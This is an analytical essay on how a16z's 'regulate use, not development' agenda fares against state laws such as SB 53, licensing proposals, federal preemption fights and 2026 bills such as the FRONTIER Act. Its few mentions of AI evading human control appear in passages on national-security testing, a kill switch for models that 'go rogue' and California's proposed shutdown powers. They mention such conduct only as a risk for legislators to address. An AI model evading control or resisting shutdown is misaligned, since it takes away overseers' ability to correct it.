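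California's SB 53, passed in 2025, uses both measures. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, but reserves its strictest duties for frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York and Illinois now have matching definitions. The compute threshold excludes large companies that don't build frontier models, and the revenue threshold keeps the strictest duties from falling on the startups Perault worries about. Because the law counts the original training run as well as later fine-tuning, a startup that fine-tunes a very large open-weight model might still count as a frontier developer, but it would avoid those duties if its revenue were below $500 million.

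### Trying out the revenue test

Appenzeller and Perault think the $5 million cutoff in a Colorado proposal would cover many startups. They do not choose a figure, but they suggest considering two much higher ones: $100 billion, from a Texas proposal, and $550 billion, from the American Innovation and Choice Online Act, an antitrust bill that Congress never passed.

The second number, $550 billion, is not really a revenue threshold, because the Senate bill let a platform's owner meet it through either annual US sales or market capitalisation (the total value of its shares). Very few companies sell that much in a year, and the technology companies that the bill's sponsors had in mind met the test through market capitalisation.

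The Texas figure also fails because a $100 billion cutoff would exempt Anthropic. Fortune reported in November 2026 that the company's third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, an annual rate of $68 billion. Appenzeller and Perault wrote that the $100 billion cutoff would probably still separate Little Tech from larger providers, but Perault later named Anthropic among the large companies that startups have to compete with. Anthropic's revenue had grown by about 47 per cent over the previous quarter, and another quarter of such growth would bring its annual rate almost exactly to $100 billion. Even then, a law based on the previous calendar year's revenue would not cover it immediately.

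California's $500 million revenue threshold works much better, because Anthropic's revenue is 136 times that. Appenzeller told Perault that most companies with around half a billion dollars in revenue have lawyers and accountants and can cope with regulation. He knew of an exception, a company with only tens of employees that reached an annual rate of $500 million after about 15 months of sales. Perault complained that SB 53 would put such a company in the same category as Google. The law would do that only if the company had also trained a frontier model, and neither of them said it had. Perault also accepted that it was fair to reply that a company with that much revenue can hire a lawyer.

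A revenue test works worst for a laboratory that sells nothing. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, co-founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024. The company said it would release no product until it had built a safe superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people. That September it announced that it had raised $1 billion from investors including a16z. A laboratory that kept to this plan would fall below every revenue threshold, including Colorado's $5 million, however powerful its models became. Perault might welcome that, since he wants researchers to be free to build before they have customers. But anyone worried about accidents during training and testing would want the law to apply in that period, before the laboratory has revenue.

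### Counting what a company spends

Ball and Ramakrishnan reject compute triggers for reasons that have little to do with startups. In late 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that works through a problem before answering and does better the longer it works. Its abilities therefore depend partly on compute used after training, which a training threshold doesn't count. A smaller version, o1-mini, could outperform many frontier models at mathematics and coding, although its training compute was almost certainly below SB 1047's threshold.

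They also find training compute increasingly hard to define. A developer may use one model to generate training data for another, or restart a failed run from a saved copy, and a legislature would have to decide whether those operations count. If states decided differently, a model could be a frontier model in one state but not in another. Appenzeller and Perault make a similar argument but draw a different conclusion from it.

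Ball and Ramakrishnan would set the threshold by a company's yearly spending. Their sample text applies to any developer that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. This resolves the puzzle about the two developers, because each counts only its own spending. The total also includes the experiments and failed runs that a count of the final run leaves out. Because the total resets every year, a small company cannot reach the threshold through a decade of modest spending.

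The test would also cover a laboratory without revenue if it spent enough. A company might try to divide its spending among subsidiaries, but courts and regulators already have ways of treating related companies as one. A more serious weakness is that if dangerous abilities spread to cheap models, a rule for the biggest spenders will miss most of the people who have them. Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge this and say they have no very good answer to it.

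Perault had objected to rules of this kind before their paper appeared. When the host of The Cognitive Revolution suggested that a safety law might cover only five, ten or fifteen companies, Perault called this "the thing we fear most". He wants startups to compete at the frontier, and he thinks writing a law for a handful of companies means accepting that there will only ever be a handful. He fears a "regulated monopoly" like the old telephone industry, in which a few companies build the best models under close supervision and everyone else has only weaker ones.

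Perault's fear is reasonable, but compliance costs at this scale do little to support it. If obeying the law cost $10 million a year, that would be 1 per cent of the budget of the smallest company covered. The cost of chips and electricity does far more to keep startups away from the frontier. Perault acknowledges that computing costs are already a barrier, but asks why the government should add another. The answer depends on what the law requires, because having to wait for permission could stop a startup altogether, while having to file a report would add an expense.

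### Licensing

In 2023 requiring permission had powerful supporters. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate subcommittee in May that the government might consider licensing and testing the most capable models. In September Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed a licensing regime run by an independent oversight body. The Institute for Law & AI's article on compute thresholds lists two later proposals. A framework from Mitt Romney and three other senators would have required a licence before deployment, and the proposed Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 would have required a permit to train or deploy models above a high compute threshold.

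In 2025, on a16z's podcast *The Little Tech Agenda for AI*, Perault described these ideas as a system in which "you literally apply for permission from the government to build the tool". He said few people still wanted such a system. He also recalled that a small group of large companies had negotiated voluntary safety commitments with the Biden White House, with no startups present. Incumbents could shape licence conditions in the same way.

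The comparison with nuclear power on that podcast came mostly from his colleague Collin McCune, the firm's head of government affairs. McCune said that American nuclear regulation had led to two or three new power plants in 50 years, which nobody had intended, and that the same approach to AI would have deprived the country of medical advances and its lead over China. Regulation is only part of the reason so few plants were built, because reactors are also very expensive and gas has often been cheap. But his warning that a licensing agency can block far more than its founders intended is fair.

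A licence favours incumbents more than most rules do. An established company can go on selling its current models while an agency considers the next one. A startup whose only model is under review has nothing to sell in the meantime and still has to pay its staff. Exempting everything below a high threshold protects startups that stay small, but one that reaches the frontier faces the delay when it is spending the most. Supporters of licensing have to argue that some models are dangerous enough to justify this, as legislators long ago decided that drugs and aircraft were.

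Perault's remark that few people want licensing is less true than it was in 2025, since at least one current proposal in Congress would require permission to work on "advanced" AI. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* that the Ban Superintelligence Act, from Representatives Greg Casar and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Senator Bernie Sanders, would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence to decide which laboratories may do this work. The department's secretary could redefine "advanced" as the technology changed, and the worst offenders could go to prison for 20 years.

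Other proposals would not require a licence. Senate negotiators have discussed letting the government block unsafe models, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Developers could release a model unless the government objected, rather than waiting for approval as they would under a licence. The administration has ruled out mandatory licensing before release, according to Mills (2026) in *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026*, though in the same month the Commerce Department required Anthropic to obtain export licences for its Mythos and Fable models. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, points out that any strict AI bill from the new Congress would still have to survive a presidential veto.

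## What the firm asked of the White House and Congress

In January 2025 President Trump ordered his advisers to write an AI Action Plan, and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy asked the public what should go into it. a16z replied in March. In *a16z's Recommendations for the National AI Action Plan*, Ramaswamy, McCune and Perault (2025) summarised the firm's requests under three headings. The firm wanted the federal government to lead in regulating AI models, the law to target harms rather than model development, and the federal government to invest in infrastructure and talent.

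The firm argued that the market for models is national and affects security and foreign relations, so states should police only harmful conduct within their borders. Under the second heading, it repeated the points of Perault's January essay and asked the administration to clarify that existing copyright law protects developers' ability to train models, which would spare them the lawsuits Casado worried about.

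The third heading covered support for open-source models, job training, and a National AI Competitiveness Institute that would give startups and researchers computing power, data and evaluation tools. The firm's precedent was the federally funded supercomputing centre at the University of Illinois, which it credits with the first web browser. Earlier browsers existed, but the centre's browser, Mosaic, was the first to become popular. Marc Andreessen helped write it there as a student.

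### What the Action Plan adopted

The White House published its plan in July 2025. It came closest to the firm's requests on open models, which it encouraged at some length. In *The State of American AI Policy*, an a16z podcast from that August, Casado, Midha and Torenberg (2025) welcomed the plan for putting open source at its centre. The plan also backed worker training, and Perault later said that Democrats who read those pages without the cover would have thought the ideas were their own.

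The plan did less to meet the firm's other requests. It supported the National AI Research Resource, an existing programme that gives researchers computing power and data, but created no new institute. It told agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding discretionary money, which is far short of having the federal government take over model regulation. It left out copyright, although Trump said in his launch speech that AI developers could not be expected to pay for every article their models learn from.

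Even the matches are poor evidence of influence. The White House received more than 10,000 comments, and OpenAI also asked in its comment for relief from state laws and for freedom to train on copyrighted work. Vice President Vance had warned in Paris against excessive AI regulation a month before a16z filed.

The firm's access is better evidence of influence. In a16z's *Catching Up on the Current Moment in AI Policy*, a conversation with Perault from April 2026, McCune credited the administration's progress to a few officials, including "our former colleague" Sriram Krishnan. Johnston says the firm successfully pushed for a later executive order against state AI laws. Access and agreement make influence plausible, but establishing it would require evidence such as a draft that officials changed after hearing from the firm.

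### The slogan and the roadmap

On 17 December 2025 the firm set out its requests to Congress in *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation*, which has nine parts. The first, on punishing harmful uses, restates Perault's argument. Four others cover public investment and the government's own use of AI: worker training, infrastructure, research and better public services. The remaining four, on children, national security, transparency and the role of Congress, are harder to reconcile with "regulate use, not development".

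To protect children, the firm accepts duties that apply before anyone is harmed. Children under 13 would need a parent's consent to use AI services. When providers know that a user is between 13 and 17, they would have to offer parental controls and disclose that the system is not a human or a licensed professional. Providers would also need written protocols for responding to users who talk about suicide. These rules regulate use, so they fit the slogan, but they involve the kind of paperwork Perault usually dislikes.

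On national security, the firm suggests that a federal office test models for dangerous capabilities, such as helping with biological or nuclear attacks or evading human control. It does not say that developers would have to hand over their models. In the same part, the firm says AI could let people with little skill attack critical infrastructure, but argues that AI adds no new risk overall because it also helps defenders. This argument is weak because attackers and defenders may not benefit equally, and someone may attack a hospital running old software before it benefits at all.

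The transparency proposal is a development rule. The developer of a base model, the general-purpose model on which others build, would have to disclose five sets of facts:

- who built it
- when it came out and what period its training data covers
- its intended uses, and whether it handles text, images or other kinds of input and output
- the languages it supports
- its terms of service or licence

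Developers would have to make these disclosures regardless of how anyone later used the model. But this would burden them very little, since most already publish this information and none of it concerns safety tests or known dangers. The firm would also exempt "less powerful" models without saying how to measure power, although Appenzeller and Perault had already rejected compute and training cost as measures.

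The roadmap mostly clarifies the firm's position. The firm had already asked for federal leadership in regulating models in March, so its call for Congress to lead on model development was not new. The disclosure duty is a small but real concession. In practice, the firm's call to regulate use rather than development is a strong presumption against development rules, which it will relax for a federal rule that places almost no burden on startups.

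In April, McCune said Democrats wanted any federal bill to include a safety framework like California's SB 53, and Perault said the firm would strongly oppose that. Perault also said he and his colleagues "hear as licensing" a requirement that a developer reach a certain score on a government benchmark before releasing a model. He is right to call it licensing, because the developer would need permission to release the model.

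He extended the term to voluntary schemes in which a developer earns some protection from lawsuits by passing an outside check, though he conceded it was probably not the right word. He worries that large companies will pass more easily and startups will have to compete without the protection. That worry is fair, but it also applies to the firm's own ideas. Its liability guide would protect developers that promptly report a model's failures, which is easier for a company with a compliance department. Perault was more open to having the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, offer many affordable benchmarks and letting customers judge the results.

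### Congress for models, states for misuse

The firm wants Congress to regulate how companies develop models, and states to enforce their own laws on fraud, civil rights, consumer protection, children's safety and mental health. Its proposed federal law would preempt (override) state rules on development. The law would also include safe harbours confirming that states could still regulate uses of AI and hear lawsuits for injuries.

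Kevin Frazier, a law fellow at the University of Texas, defended this split in a16z's *Who Regulates AI?*, a November 2025 conversation with Perault and Ramaswamy. He said a state may set its own speed limits, but letting California redesign every car's engine would cause nationwide chaos. California has influenced engines for half a century, because the Clean Air Act lets it seek permission for stricter emissions standards that other states may copy, and carmakers complained but adapted. McCune compared AI with finance, where nobody would abolish the federal regulators and leave the whole industry to California. But a bank needs a charter before it can open, so his example supports a much stronger federal regulator than the firm wants.

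Perault presents the split as a constitutional principle. *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* (Perault and Ramaswamy 2025) argues that Congress governs the national market, and that its failure to act does not give states the authority to pass sweeping AI laws. But states' authority does not depend on Congress failing to act. As Ramaswamy himself told Frazier, the federal government has only the powers the Constitution lists, while states have a general power to regulate conduct within their borders. The Constitution gives Congress power over interstate commerce, but it does not distinguish between making a product and using it.

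The firm had already supported a blunter measure, a ten-year moratorium on enforcing many state AI laws, which the House of Representatives passed in May 2025 as part of a budget bill. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Law Preemption Report* (2025) warned that the moratorium could eliminate many kinds of state protection and leave a "regulatory vacuum", since Congress was offering nothing in their place. McCune says the moratorium almost passed, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

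Perault replies that the moratorium exempted laws of general application, so states could still have punished AI-enabled fraud under an ordinary fraud statute. He adds that the firm would give states more freedom than the moratorium did, by letting them pass fraud laws that single out AI. The firm therefore supported a measure that would have stopped states from passing laws it says they should be free to pass.

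Preemption limited to development would affect far fewer laws. *Regulating the Tool or the Trouble?*, an International Center for Law & Economics survey of state AI bills, found that roughly three-quarters dealt with uses rather than the design or development of models. Most would probably survive a federal law of the kind a16z describes. This answers the fear that preemption would wipe out state AI law, but it also weakens the firm's argument that preemption would help startups. If states keep their power over uses, a startup selling in 50 states will still have 50 sets of those rules to follow. Companies that train large models have the most to gain.

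Perault described a portfolio company that had been unaware of a state bill that would have put it out of business. He did not say whether the bill regulated AI use or development. If it regulated use, the firm's proposal to regulate use rather than development would not have ruled it out.

Counts of bills also exaggerate the problem. The firm cites more than 1,500 bills introduced in the first months of 2026, but Perault says around 200 were enacted in 2025. The Institute for Family Studies' *Patchwork or Consensus?* examined 276 enacted bills, including budgets that only fund AI research. According to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), three states have enacted oversight laws for frontier AI: California, New York and Illinois.

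The boundary between regulating use and regulating development is hard to draw. The International Center for Law & Economics gives the example of a fraud statute that makes a model's developer jointly liable for fraud that others commit with it. The developer has to change the model to avoid liability, so a statute that appears to regulate conduct in practice regulates development. Lawsuits over injuries can do the same. If a Texas jury decides that a chatbot's design was defective, the developer will probably change it for everyone. The firm's safe harbours would preserve such lawsuits. The firm would also keep state rules on children's safety, which can also determine a chatbot's design.

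The objection about a vacuum also applies to the roadmap. The three state laws cover safety frameworks and incident reporting. If Congress replaced them with the firm's five disclosures, federal law would require a developer to state which languages its model supports but not to report a serious accident.

### Weighing burdens in court

Where Congress has not acted, companies can still challenge state laws under the dormant Commerce Clause, a limit on states that courts infer from Congress's power over interstate commerce. It stops states from favouring local businesses and, in some circumstances, from regulating conduct outside their borders. Under the Supreme Court's 1970 decision in *Pike v. Bruce Church*, courts can also strike down a law whose burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" in relation to its local benefits.

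Ramaswamy and Perault (2026) point out in *The Evidence Gap* that judges have little information for this weighing. The test also doesn't specify how far a law's costs must exceed its benefits for the law to fail. A law that costs $2 for every $1 of benefit might survive, and nobody knows whether one that costs $3 or $4 would. Elon Musk's company xAI sued over Colorado's AI law a week before the essay appeared, partly on these grounds.

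They propose that every state AI bill come with an estimate of its costs, evidence of the harm it addresses, and a list of the less burdensome alternatives that legislators considered. Once a bill became law, a government office would report every six to twelve months on whether the predictions had come true. The White House's regulatory review office would analyse state laws that the US attorney general or commerce secretary had flagged as burdensome. Companies could report their compliance costs anonymously to the Commerce Department. State attorneys general would document the benefits of their own laws and the costs that other states' laws impose on them.

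Better evidence would help, and Ramaswamy and Perault accept that it might support some laws as well as undermine others. But their system would collect evidence of costs more easily than evidence of benefits. A company knows what it paid its lawyers, and nobody could check whether it exaggerated under an anonymous scheme. Someone whom a law protected from fraud has no such record to submit and probably doesn't know that the law helped. The proposal is also somewhat inconsistent with the firm's dislike of impact assessments, since it would require legislatures to write them, though a legislature can spare the staff more easily than a two-person startup can.

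The courts may not help the firm much. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to a California law that bans the sale of pork from closely confined pigs, even though nearly all the affected farms were in other states. That law regulates how producers make a product, and the firm says states should not regulate AI that way.

### From the moratorium to a federal floor

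Trump's executive order of December 2025 directed the Commerce Department to identify burdensome state AI laws and created a Justice Department task force to challenge them in court. An executive order cannot itself preempt state law, so the White House followed it with a short framework for Congress to turn into a bill. The framework called for preempting state AI laws that impose undue burdens while preserving states' traditional police powers. Perault was pleased that it addressed AI-enabled fraud and contained few proposals on AI development. He said it was right to leave the details to Congress.

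The administration then moved towards regulating development. On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an order on cybersecurity and frontier models. Rubin, Gass and colleagues explain in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026) that the order told the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, which is what a16z recommends. It also told agencies to design, by 1 August, a voluntary process for developers to consult the government before releasing a model. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) adds that the process includes a review period before release and classified benchmarks run by the National Security Agency.

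This order ruled out mandatory licensing, as the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) notes. But by 26 June, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), the administration had revoked public access to Anthropic's Fable model, and OpenAI appeared to be limiting GPT-5.6 to a few American companies at the government's request. The foundation called this a de facto licensing system, and it also fits the definition of licensing that Perault gave in April.

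Two days after Trump's order, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would preempt state laws on AI development for three years, according to a news report carried by ArcaMax. In return, developers of frontier models would face reporting duties, mandatory outside audits and possible fines, according to Samp, Tobey and colleagues in *US Federal*. Maldonado (2026) praised the use of licensed auditors in *The Great American AI Act Seeks Good Governance*.

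The draft would replace state duties with federal ones, the trade that critics of the moratorium had asked for. It gave a16z the division of power it wanted, but with much heavier obligations than the roadmap's five disclosures. Many Democrats thought even those obligations didn't go far enough. The leaders of the House Democrats' Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy rejected the draft the day it came out, saying in their *House AI Commission Joint Statement on Proposed Discussion Draft on AI* (2026) that it "does not meet the enormity of the moment".

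In July Obernolte introduced a successor, the FRONTIER Act, with Trahan among the cosponsors. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the bill would vary duties by developer size and set uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork. Varying duties by size addresses part of Perault's concern about startups, though the bill still included independent audits.

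Opinion in Congress kept moving away from the firm's position. By September more lawmakers were willing to regulate AI development, according to McDaniel (2026) in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*. Hashim and Irwin (2026) report in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* that in October Brett Guthrie, the Republican chairman of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, said he supported a kill switch for models that "go rogue".

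On 19 November, after Democrats had won control of Congress, Trahan outlined a revised FRONTIER Act. Federal law would now set a minimum that states could exceed. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) explain in *Policy can still work on short timelines* that the bill also added a category of catastrophic risk from AI systems that improve their successors. Obernolte has not formally joined the new version.

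Two more bills had followed by early December. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and that none would preempt stronger state laws. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, the only one with a Republican sponsor, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let CAISI limit how quickly developers increase their models' capabilities. It would also make developers liable for unintended harm their models cause to third parties. Most of its provisions would take effect only after 18 months. Throughout 2025, the firm asked Congress to take the lead on regulating model development, and these bills would do that but leave the state laws in place.

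California is preparing to go further. On 18 November it published a report, commissioned by Governor Newsom, recommending that the state be given power to cap AI self-improvement and order emergency shutdowns. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra says he will work with the legislature from January to carry out the recommendations. Under the split a16z proposes, California could have neither power. Without preemption, the question would probably go to the courts. A shutdown power would be hard to judge under the balancing test because its main benefit would be preventing a disaster that has never happened, and no cost report or six-month review could reliably estimate that benefit.
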